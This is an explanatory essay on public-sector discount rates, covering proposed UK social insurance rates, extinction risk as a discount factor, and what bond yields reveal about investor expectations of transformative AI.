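Suppose three programmes each have an expected benefit of £100 million next year, and the economy faces the same 1% chance of a disaster as before. The first pays £100 million whatever happens. The second is a business park that earns £101 million in an ordinary year and nothing in the disaster. The third is a vaccine programme that saves £10 billion if the disaster happens and nothing otherwise.

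To compare them, an analyst multiplies each benefit by its probability and by what a pound is worth at the time:

- Safe payment: £100 million × 1.005 = £100.5 million
- Business park: 0.99 × £101 million × 1 = £100 million
- Vaccine programme: 0.01 × £10 billion × 1.5 = £150 million

The business park is worth slightly less than the safe payment, and the vaccine programme is worth about one and a half times as much. To get the same results through the discount rate, the analyst adds a premium for the business park and subtracts one for the vaccine programme. The rare-disaster adjustment has already lowered the risk-free rate for every project, because even a safe payment is useful in a disaster. The negative premium lowers the rate further for projects whose benefits come mostly in disasters.

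Freeman and Groom set this premium at −0.5% for social insurance projects, which gives a rate of 2% − 0.5% = 1.5% for the first thirty years. They propose 1% for years 31 to 75 and 0.75% for years 76 to 125. For standard projects, they propose 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% over the same periods. The rates fall over time because growth may settle at a permanently lower level.

To find the weight of a benefit in year 75, an analyst applies the first rate for thirty years and the second for the next forty-five:

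- Standard project: 1 / (1.03^30 × 1.025^45) = 0.14
- Social insurance project: 1 / (1.015^30 × 1.01^45) = 0.41

| Benefit arrives in | Old schedule | Proposed standard | Proposed social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 75 years | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 125 years | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

A social insurance benefit in 75 years therefore has the same weight as a standard benefit in 30 years. The choice of category affects a benefit's weight far more than the cut in the headline rate does. In year 75, moving from the old schedule to the new standard one raises the weight by less than half, while moving the benefit into the social insurance category triples the weight.

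### What belongs in the rate

Freeman and Groom's rule that the discount rate should reflect only timing and systematic risk allows projects in different departments, such as a hospital and a flood wall, to be compared. The comparison would be unreliable if each department could lower its rate because its work is special.

The rule also suits a vaccine stockpile whose doses expire after ten years and may stop working sooner if the virus changes. Analysts can forecast a benefit that declines for ten years and is zero after that, a pattern no single yearly rate could produce.

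The same principle applies to other considerations that people have wanted to include in the discount rate. If nature becomes scarcer, its price in the appraisal should rise. If a project helps a poor region, the analyst should give its benefits more weight.

Many of the academics and survey respondents whom Freeman and Groom consulted worried that the Green Book's methods for making these adjustments were not developed enough. This objection is serious because officials who remove a factor from the rate before they have a good way to estimate it may leave it out entirely.

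Freeman and Groom would replace the separate 1.5% discount rate for health with a money value for each healthy year that rises over time and is discounted at the standard rate. When the standard rate was 3.5%, this would have changed little. At 3%, the result depends on how fast the value of health rises. If it rises by 2% a year, a healthy year in thirty years counts for 75% of one today. If it rises by 1.5%, in line with the new growth forecast, that healthy year counts for 64%, the same as under the separate health rate. Freeman and Groom accept about 2% as a default, but with incomes growing by 1.5%, this implies that people will pay a growing share of their income for health. They want researchers to estimate this directly.

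Holmes argues that health differs from money because people can't trade or save it. He thinks many people would accept slightly worse health now in return for better health when they are older, which is hard to reconcile with a high discount rate for health. But Freeman and Groom's method puts a price on health in each year, and that price can rise as fast as the evidence supports. The method does not require that anyone can save health.

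Freeman and Groom's method would also limit public bodies' freedom to set their own discount rates. A body could depart from the standard rate only because of when its benefits arrive or how they vary with the economy. Holmes says it is unclear what NICE, which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund, bases its rate on.

### Does a yearly premium suit a pandemic?

A pound is worth more during a pandemic, whether the pandemic comes next year or in sixty years. A discount rate can't easily capture this, because its effect is small for benefits that arrive soon and grows for later ones. Adding a premium of −0.5% to the risk-free rate raises the present value of a benefit by 0.5% if it arrives in one year and by 16% if it arrives in thirty. In the disaster example, the right increase is about 50% whenever the benefit arrives, but the premium produces an increase that large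 only for benefits about eighty years away.

Suppose a vaccine plant costs £420 million to build and £20 million a year to keep ready for thirty years. Each year there is a 1% chance of a pandemic in which the plant would save £4 billion, so its expected benefit is £40 million a year. An analyst could discount at the standard rate or the social insurance rate. Alternatively, she could multiply the benefit by the value of a pound in the pandemic relative to a pound received for certain, then discount everything at the risk-free 2%.

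| Method | Net present value |
|---|---|
| Standard rate of 3% | −£28 million |
| Social insurance rate of 1.5% | £60 million |
| Higher value for pandemic-year pounds, consumption falls 10% | £150 million |
| Higher value for pandemic-year pounds, consumption falls 28% | £480 million |

The plant fails the appraisal at the standard rate and passes under the other methods. But using the 1.5% rate gives the plant less than half the value that adjusting the benefits directly does, even for a pandemic that lowers consumption by only 10%. The lower rate also gives more weight to the plant's future running costs, although those are unrelated to insurance.

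A yearly premium fits better when the danger is a long decline. If disasters and wars leave society permanently poorer, the chance that people are poor grows with time, and so does the value of a project that would help them. Freeman and Groom define social insurance partly as projects that bring the greatest benefits when society is in lasting decline. They also use the term for pandemic programmes, where the need may last two or three years. For those programmes, an analyst should adjust the benefits directly, which Freeman and Groom's principles allow.

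The premium also looks small by their own figures. If a beta of 0.4–0.5 justifies a premium of 1%, a premium of −0.5% corresponds to a beta of only about −0.2, which is a weak relationship for projects whose benefits arise almost entirely in bad times.

However, a very successful programme reduces the hardship that made its benefits so valuable, so each further pound it restores is worth less. In the 28% disaster, the first pound of lost consumption restored is worth about 1.5 times an ordinary pound. The last is worth the same as an ordinary pound, and the average over the whole loss is about 1.2. An analyst valuing a programme large enough to prevent the disaster should therefore use 1.2 instead of 1.5. The 28% row in the table is right only if the plant prevents a small part of the damage.

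The other is that pandemic programmes mostly save lives. If people become 28% poorer, each can pay less for a small reduction in the risk of death. If the value of a statistical life falls in proportion to income, each life saved is valued at 28% fewer pounds. Each pound is worth about 1.5 times as much, so in welfare terms the life counts for less than 10% more than in an ordinary year. This is reasonable, because a death isn't much worse when the country is poor. The insurance argument is strong for lost jobs and income, but it adds little to the case for saving lives, which has to rest on the number of people saved.

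Analysts can make a mistake when they combine the proposed rules for health and social insurance. If the value of a healthy year rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 1.5%, a healthy year saved in thirty years counts for 16% more than one saved today. The calculation assumes that people in the pandemic are both rich enough to pay the full future price for health and poor enough for every pound to deserve extra weight. Analysts can avoid this contradiction by estimating what people would pay during the pandemic itself.

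### Which programmes would qualify

Under the proposal, a department would need the Treasury's consent to use the 1.5% rate. The department would have to show that the project protects society against severe, widespread harm and that its benefits are highest when the economy is doing very badly. Besides pandemic programmes, Freeman and Groom mention protection against war and the largest terrorist attacks.

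Many safety programmes would fail the second test. A flood wall may save a town, but most floods have little effect on national income, and the buildings the wall protects become more valuable as the country gets richer. An asbestos rule saves about as many people in a boom as in a slump. Cutting emissions would pass only if climate damage were worst when the world is poor, and roughly the opposite is true in DICE-2023.

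A store for nuclear waste falls between the two categories. The chance of a leak has little to do with the economy, so the premium should be about zero. On the proposed risk-free schedule, a benefit in 75 years would have a weight of 0.28, compared with 0.14 at the standard rate and 0.41 at the social insurance rate. The department could ask for its own premium, which Freeman and Groom would allow if the department had good evidence. They also say that good evidence on how public projects vary with the economy is scarce in Britain, so most such projects would probably get the standard rate.

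Other programmes, such as extra hospital beds, help in ordinary winters and are vital in a pandemic. Suppose 80% of the beds' expected benefit comes in ordinary years and 20% in disasters like the one above. Their benefits are then worth about 10% more than the same benefits without any risk, which justifies neither the full standard premium nor the full social insurance discount. Adjusting the benefits directly values this mixture correctly and removes a department's incentive to describe its hospital as a pandemic defence.

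AI safety work may not qualify for the 1.5% rate, even if it prevents a catastrophe. Suppose that by 2056 people are either 1.5 times as rich as today, because AI has advanced slowly, or three times as rich, because it has advanced quickly. A serious accident happens only in the second case and makes people 28% poorer. That leaves them 2.16 times as rich as people today, and richer than they would have been with slow progress. With μ = 1.25, a pound is worth 63% as much to them as to people in the slow case. The programme's benefits therefore come when society is relatively rich, which calls for a positive premium. The answer changes if the accident destroys more than half of everyone's income, because people would then be poorer than in the slow case. A department that wanted the 1.5% rate would have to say which kind of accident its programme would prevent.

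Such a programme might also be too large for any standard discount rate and need the full welfare analysis that Freeman and Groom recommend for transformational projects. The IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a commentary by British actuaries, lists technological innovation among the transformational changes governments now face.

Many of the academics and survey respondents wanted the Treasury to go further and set a risk premium for every project. Freeman and Groom thought this would be too much work for small and medium-sized projects. They note that some other countries publish betas for different kinds of project, but departments seldom use them, even when they would lower the discount rate. This suggests that officials may underuse the social insurance rate as well as abuse it.

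Freeman and Groom also want departments to stop testing how their results change with the discount rate. They argue that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. A single rate does make it harder for a department to pick the figure that favours its project. But the vaccine plant fails at 3% and passes at 1.5%, and officials have to judge which category it belongs in. A minister deciding whether to build it should see both results and the assumption about the pandemic that explains the difference.

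## Human extinction: when the danger itself sets the rate

Most pandemics leave survivors who need help more than usual, but extinction would leave nobody to help. The risk of extinction therefore gives even a person with no pure time preference a reason to discount. She may care as much about welfare in 2126 as about welfare today, but she still has to multiply the future welfare by the chance that anyone is alive then.

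If humanity faces the same chance M of dying out every year, its chance of surviving t years is (1 − M)^t. Multiplying the welfare of year t by this number has the same effect as discounting it at a yearly rate of about M. The Stern Review put M at 0.1%, which gives humanity nearly a 10% chance of dying out within a century.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord discounts the value of humanity's future only for the risk of extinction. He sets δ at zero. He also leaves out the growth term, which reflects the fact that extra money matters less to richer people, because having a future doesn't matter less as people get richer.

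M should cover only events that kill everyone. A nuclear war that left a few million survivors would not justify discounting the harm from buried waste, because the survivors might no longer know to stay away from it.

### Why births offset death but not extinction

The risk of individual death also makes people discount, since someone who may die before next year has a reason to consume now. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates this risk from the risk of extinction. In its model, each year everyone has the same chance m of dying, whatever their age, and humanity has a chance M of dying out. A selfish person enjoys next year's consumption only if she survives both risks, so her yearly discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m), and the two risks affect it in the same way.

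Someone who values the welfare of her whole family line (her dynasty) also counts the people who will be born. If births happen at a yearly rate b, her discount factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). When births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and individual mortality drops out. Only M remains, or as Growiec and Prettner put it, "we had better not all die on the same day," because extinction kills the children too.

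Growiec and Prettner also take the viewpoint of a "selfish gene", the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for a gene that natural selection favours because it spreads copies of itself. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so one birth doesn't fully make up for one death. They represent this loss by raising (1 + b) to a power α between 0 and 1.

The table uses m = 1.25%, which gives an average life of 80 years, a constant population and, as an illustration, α = 0.5.

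| Whose welfare counts | Yearly discount factor | Rate at M = 0.1% | Rate at M = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 1.35% | 2.24% |
| Selfish gene | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)^α | 0.73% | 1.62% |
| Dynasty | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Social planner, in the long run | (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) | 0.1% | 1% |

Raising M from 0.1% to 1% adds about 0.9 percentage points in every row. Population growth can offset this for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, because later years contain more people. With M at 0.1% and population growth of 0.5% a year, later years would count for more than the present. A planner who cares about average welfare would still discount at M.

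The discounting comes from not knowing when extinction will happen. If a planner knew that humanity would end in exactly 500 years, they would give full weight to every year before that date and none to later years.

### Does admitting the danger weaken the case for reducing it?

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who accept a higher risk of extinction become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. They offer this to explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

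The reasoning is sound for ordinary investments. A sea wall that prevents a flood in fifty years keeps 95% of its value when M is 0.1% and 61% when M is 1%, because humanity may be extinct by then. But a measure against extinction changes M itself. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, which covers almost every relevant case, since nobody would pay for a measure they expected to fail.

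The paradox also explains present neglect poorly. Growiec and Prettner say that politicians now behave as if M were about zero. If so, a high M can't be making them too impatient to act.

Whether a higher M weakens the incentive depends on how long the danger lasts. If M stays constant forever, the whole future, including this year, is worth 1/M years of present welfare, assuming that each year humanity survives is equally good. That is 1,000 years at 0.1%, 100 years at 1% and 10 years at 10%. If a risk of 1% a year lasts only twenty years and then falls to 0.01%, the future is worth far more:

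(1 − 0.99^20) / 0.01 + 0.99^20 × 10,000 ≈ 8,200 years

The first part is the expected welfare of the twenty dangerous years, which is about 18 years' worth. The rest is the 82% chance of surviving those years, multiplied by the average of 10,000 years that follow.

Removing this year's risk raises the chance of reaching next year by M, so the gain is M times the value of the future from next year on. The table compares a danger that never ends with one that lasts twenty years and then falls to 0.01%.

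| Yearly risk now | Future if the risk is permanent | Gain from removing this year's risk | Future if the risk lasts 20 years | Gain from removing this year's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 1 year | 9,800 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year | 8,200 years | 83 years |
| 10% | 10 years | 1 year | 1,200 years | 136 years |

If the annual extinction risk M is permanent, eliminating it for one year gains one year of welfare, whatever the value of M. When M is higher, eliminating it for a year is more likely to prevent extinction, but humanity's expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel. The paradox holds only if a measure cuts the risk by a fixed amount. Cutting it by 0.1 percentage points for one year is worth a full year of welfare when M is 0.1%, but only a tenth of a year when M is 1%.

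When a danger is temporary, a higher risk usually strengthens the incentive to reduce it. For a danger lasting twenty years, the gain from removing this year's risk rises to about 190 years when the yearly risk is 5%. At higher risks the gain falls, because surviving this year helps little if one of the next nineteen will probably be fatal. At 20% a year, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving all twenty years, and the gain is down to 30 years.

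Even a selfish person has a strong reason to want the danger removed. In the twenty-year case with a 1% risk, removing this year's risk gives her about eight more months of life on average. If eight billion people each gain eight months, the total would justify a great deal of spending, even without counting anyone born later.

### Thorstad and Ord on how long the danger lasts

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. (The term also covers other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, but the calculations here treat it all as extinction.) Spread evenly over the century, that risk is about 0.18% a year, and if it continued at that rate forever, the future would be worth about 550 years. But Ord attributes nearly all of the danger to human technology, and puts natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at only one in ten thousand per century.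 If only those remained after this century, the future would be worth about 830,000 years, which is the five-in-six chance of surviving the century times the average of a million years that would follow. Ord thinks people may be able to reduce the risk, so he doesn't discount the distant future at today's level of danger.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues that people who believe the present danger is high can't simply assume it will pass. He starts from a model by Ord in which every century is equally good and carries the same extinction risk r. In this model, cutting the current century's risk by a fraction f is worth f centuries of present welfare, whatever r is, so halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size is worth about ten months of one person's life, so helping a few people out of poverty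 might do more good.

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions. If later centuries are better, because more people live in them or live better lives, preventing extinction becomes more valuable, but its value also falls faster as risk rises. Suppose value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is ten times as good as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half as much as the present century when r is 20%, and fifty times as much when r is 0.2%. If all centuries are instead equally valuable, permanently cutting the risk by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century at r = 20%.

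The most influential assumption is the time of perils, Thorstad's term for a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. The table gives his results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of present welfare. The risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

| Danger lasts | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
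| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should do a lot to survive it, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

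Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would cut risk by the huge factor required. He accepts that settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a pathogen or a hostile AI could probably still reach them on Mars.

Thorstad gives more weight to an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety until the risk is close to zero. Thorstad replies that the dangers that worry people most come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. Each country would also rather leave the expense to others.

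These objections show only that risk might stay high. Thorstad judges the arguments for a short period of danger inconclusive, and he leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the danger, which he says is too large a question for one paper. He denies that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable, but not that it is worth doing. Even in his least favourable case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth ten years of the whole world's welfare. Cutting it by a millionth is worth about 800,000 years of life. If that cost $100 million, each year of life would cost $125, which is cheap by the standards of most health programmes.

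The disagreement matters much less to anyone with a positive δ. With δ at zero, removing one year's 1% risk is worth 83 years if the danger lasts twenty years, and one year if it never ends. At the 0.5% that Freeman and Groom recommend, it is worth about 1.6 years and 0.7 years, because even an endless and perfectly safe future would be worth only about 200 years. Thorstad suggests that people who don't want the far future to dominate every decision could rely on persistent extinction risk instead of pure time preference. One advantage of this position is that evidence could disprove it.

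### Uncertainty about the risk

A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year looks reasonable over a century, but over thousands of years it makes extinction almost certain, and nobody knows enough about the distant future to be that confident. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that at this rate humanity has a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000.

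The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Suppose an analyst considers 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely, and expects whichever is right to hold forever. As with uncertain investment returns, she should average the results, which here are the chances of survival, rather than the rates.

| Years from now | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 0.01% | Average | Equivalent yearly rate |
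|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.045% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 31% | 0.024% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 18% | 0.017% |

The equivalent rate falls towards 0.01% because humanity is unlikely to survive for long if the risk is high. Anyone alive in 5,000 years would have good reason to think the low figure was correct. The expected value of the future is 5,500 years, compared with about 1,800 years at the average rate of 0.055%.

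This gives much more weight to distant benefits. It raises the value of removing a particular danger of known size, but not the value of removing all of this year's risk, which is worth one year of welfare under either figure. For example, if an asteroid has a 0.001% chance of wiping out humanity this year, preventing that is worth about 20 days of the world's welfare, compared with less than four days if M were certainly 0.1%.

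The possibility that the risk is high now and will fall later matters more. *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes dangers that persist, such as nuclear war, from dangers that accompany a transition. Superintelligent AI may kill everyone when it first appears, but if people survive that, the danger may largely be over. Such AI may also be impossible to build, in which case the danger never existed. Treating this kind of danger as a yearly risk that continues forever makes long-term survival seem much less likely than it is.

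Even a small chance of lasting safety can greatly increase the value of reducing risk now. If a risk of 1% a year has a 10% chance of falling to 0.01% after twenty years, and otherwise never falls, removing this year's risk is worth about 9 years of welfare, compared with one year if the danger is certain to continue. Thorstad's conclusion therefore requires considerable confidence that the danger will last. But nearly all of those 9 years come from the 10% chance, and nobody has a good way to estimate that chance. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and when a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement.

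### When a decision changes the risk

M can serve as a discount rate only if government decisions don't change it. A defence system that permanently lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.1%, for example, raises the expected value of the future from 100 years to 1,000.

An analyst who treats the original 1% as a fixed discount rate finds only a tenth of the true gain. She calculates that the system cuts the risk by 0.9 percentage points each year and that each cut protects a future worth 100 years, for a yearly gain of 0.9 years of welfare. Discounted at 1% forever, these gains total 90 years. She has ignored that the system makes people more likely to be around for its later benefits and lengthens the future it protects.

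Discounting every option at the same extinction rate can also hide a danger. Suppose a new technology would make everyone 10% better off every year but raise the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.2%. Without the technology, the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare. With it, the future is expected to last only 500 years, each 10% better, so it is worth 550. If an analyst discounts both options at 0.1%, the technology seems to raise the total from 1,000 to 1,100. If she notices the extra danger and discounts both at 0.2%, it seems to raise the total from 500 to 550. Either way, she approves a technology that cuts the expected value of the future by 45%.

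## Fast growth from AI and what interest rates say about it

A technology that endangers humanity may also make people much richer, and faster growth raises the discount rate through the μg term of the Ramsey rule. With δ = 0.5% and μ = 1.25, a rise in growth from 1.5% to 10% a year would raise the rate from about 2.4% to 13% (0.5% + 1.25 × 10%).

Forecasts of growth with AI vary widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030, which would raise the discount rate by at most 0.6 points. Researchers who write about "explosive growth" often mean at least 30% a year, and growth of 30% would give a discount rate of 38%.

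### Money and lives in a richer future

Growth of 10% a year for thirty years makes people about 20 times as rich. An extra pound at that point does 2.4% as much good as an extra pound now, and pure time preference lowers its present value to 2%. A measure that saves a fixed £1,000 in 2056 is therefore worth about £20 today.

A death avoided is different, because richer people will pay more for each small cut in their risk of dying. Suppose the value of a statistical life rises by ε% whenever income rises by 1%. The rising value offsets part of the discount rate, which leaves:

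net rate for lives = δ + (μ − ε)g

If the value of a life rises one for one with income, ε = 1 and the net rate at 10% growth is 13% − 10% = 3%. The table makes that assumption. (Like the other calculations in this section with fast growth, it uses continuous compounding.)

| Yearly growth | Rate for money | £1,000 in 30 years is worth | Net rate for lives | A life saved in 30 years counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
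| 1.5% | 2.4% | £490 | 0.9% | 77% |
| 5% | 6.75% | £132 | 1.75% | 59% |
| 10% | 13% | £20 | 3% | 41% |
| 30% | 38% | 1p | 8% | 9% |

Even the 3% rate is hard to defend. Only 0.5 points of it are pure time preference, and the other 2.5 arise because the sum people will pay for safety grows more slowly than the value of an extra pound falls. After thirty years of 10% growth, that difference makes a death count for 47% as much in welfare terms as a death today, even without pure time preference. But being 20 times as rich doesn't halve what people lose by dying. If a death is just as bad for them as for us, ε must equal μ. Growth then has no effect on the net rate, which falls to 0.5%, and a life saved in 2056 counts for 86% as much as one saved today.

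At ordinary growth rates, the choice of ε makes a moderate difference. If the value of a life rises only half as fast as income, a life saved in thirty years counts for 61% of a life saved today at 1.5% growth, but 9% at 10% growth. The study of ε that Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to carry out would therefore matter much more if growth sped up.

Analysts also have to use the same growth forecast for the discount rate and for the benefits. Freeman and Groom found that some departments already fail to do this. If a department discounted at 13% but kept the default assumption that the value of health rises 2% a year, a life saved in 2056 would count for 4% as much as one saved today.

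### When fast growth is only a possibility

Nobody knows whether AI will speed up growth this much. As with uncertain investment returns, an analyst should average the present values, not the growth rates. Suppose growth over the next thirty years will be either 1.5% or 10% a year.

| Chance of 10% growth | Equivalent rate for money over 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 3.3% |
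| 50% | 4.6% |
| 90% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 13% |

A one-in-ten chance of fast growth adds only about a third of a percentage point to the discount rate, because the slow case dominates the average. A rate near 13% makes sense only if fast growth is almost certain.

### Why expected AI should raise interest rates

Investors have money at stake when they forecast growth, so interest rates might contain useful evidence about AI. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be very high if investors expected transformative AI. They define transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

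The argument that interest rates would rise if people expected transformative AI applies whether they expect it to be beneficial or fatal. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects everyone to be dead. If people save less and try to borrow more, interest rates rise.

They start with the Ramsey rule. With pure time preference of 1% and μ = 1, growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A yearly risk of extinction adds to the rate in the same way as pure time preference. They find that faster growth and extinction risk also raise the rate in models where people can't insure their incomes and in models with overlapping generations.

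Chow and his co-authors tested the link with growth using yields on inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts from 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of ten-year growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point, on average across their estimates. They predicted a rise, but this is less than half the 1.25 points that μ = 1.25 implies. Changes in expected growth also explained at most 10% of the variation in real rates. They reply that a jump to 30% growth would outweigh all other influences on rates. Even at half a point for each point of growth, a rise from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to interest rates.

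Their evidence on extinction is indirect. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but they don't show that bond investors think about extinction.

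When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online in January 2023, the real yield on thirty-year US government bonds was about 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. In the second case, they estimated that investors who saw the mistake could make $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone. They presented this as one model to consider among several.

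### Why rates might stay low anyway

One reply is that AI may not enrich the people who set bond prices. Suppose AI raises the consumption of company owners by 11% a year while workers' consumption falls by 1% a year. If only workers hold bonds, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 0.5% − 1.25% = −0.75%, even though the economy as a whole may be growing fast.

Chow and colleagues answer that wealthy investors count for more in asset prices, so their wish to spend early would push rates up. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The first answer is only partly convincing. Owners would certainly want to borrow from workers at −0.75%, but lenders might not accept uncertain future AI profits as security. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model in which different people hold different assets. According to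 the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in that model rises from 2% to 11%, the risk-free rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. This shows that fast growth and low rates can occur together, but not how likely that is.

Investors who think rates are too low may also be unable to profit from that belief, a problem economists call limits to arbitrage. Suppose an investor borrows a bond that will pay £1,000 in thirty years and sells it for £521, a yield of 2.2%, planning to buy it back for less once yields rise. If the yield first falls to 1.2%, the bond will cost £699, and her lender may force her to close the trade at a loss of £178. She also needs other investors to change their minds before AI causes extinction or makes everyone rich, because profits would be useless to her in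 the first case and worth little in the second. A few well-informed traders may therefore have little effect on yields. But households can act on the same belief by saving less, without trading bonds, and rates would rise if enough of them did so.

Precautionary saving also pulls rates down. If people don't know how fast consumption will grow, they save more in case it grows slowly. In the standard model, with v for the variance of yearly consumption growth, the rate becomes:

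r = δ + μg − ½μ²v

Suppose expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, which adds 10 points to the rate. Uncertainty about AI could cancel this increase because it concerns which path the economy will follow for decades. Over thirty years, a standard deviation of 6.5 points in the average growth rate is enough, which is about the uncertainty of an investor who thinks average growth could plausibly be anywhere from −3% to 23% a year. If the uncertainty were only about fluctuations from year to year, the standard deviation of yearly growth would have to be about 36%, which seems impossible given that it is roughly 2% in Britain.

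Chow and colleagues accept two more cases in which growth might not raise rates. AI might keep producing new goods that make extra money as valuable as before, or people might care only about how their consumption compares with others'. In either case, the 13% rate would also be wrong for public decisions, because its growth term would no longer apply.

### Bond yields around AI model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how bond investors respond to news about AI. The original study covered model releases in 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 version extends it to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds for thirty trading days before and after each release, and compared the results with those for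 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

Bond yields fell around the AI model releases, some by more than 0.1 percentage points, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began before the release, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some models.

Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress, and they did not rise around the other 13.

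The evidence is fairly strong but not conclusive. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, random dates would produce a result as extreme as the one for all 30 releases about 4% of the time with a window of fifteen trading days on either side, and 13% of the time with thirty. For the 17 faster releases, the figures are 0.7% and 4%. Removing any single release changes the result little, but removing certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

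In the simplest model, falling yields mean investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or abundance so great that money no longer matters. With μ = 2, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme event by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total drop is 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the chance of an extreme event. The latter is hard to believe, because investors would have had to start out thinking that chance was at least 2.9% a year.

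A change in the chance of an extreme event can't be the whole explanation. Neither ordinary nor inflation-linked bonds would be worth anything after such an event, so a change in its probability should move both prices by the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi found that the prices of longer-dated ordinary bonds rose more than those of inflation-linked bonds.

In other explanations, including Maresca's model, good news about AI lowers yields without lowering expected growth. Ricardo Caballero suggests that gains from AI go mainly to wealthy households, which save much of the money. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US government default, which is some evidence against that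 idea. The investment firm PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a smaller term premium, the extra return investors require for holding long-term bonds.

Whether a model is open or closed may also matter. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) distinguishes open models, which anyone can download, from closed models, which the public cannot. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise his results, yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones. None of the main explanations obviously predicts this difference.

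These findings weaken the claim that low yields show investors don't expect transformative AI. If news of faster progress lowers yields, low yields could partly reflect investors taking AI seriously. Other market evidence also suggests high expectations for AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026) note in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. They warn that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. Still, the argument of Chow and his co-authors probably holds in the extreme case. If nearly all investors were sure of 30% growth within a few years, long-term rates would stay near 2% only in unusual circumstances.

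### What bond yields can tell a safety planner

With δ = 0.5% and μ = 1.25, at least three quite different sets of expectations would produce the thirty-year real yield of 2.2% that British index-linked bonds offered in June 2026:

- Growth will certainly be about 1.4% a year.
- There is a 10% chance of 10% growth, and otherwise growth will be 1.1%.
- There is a 10% chance that humanity dies out within thirty years, and otherwise growth will be 1.1%.

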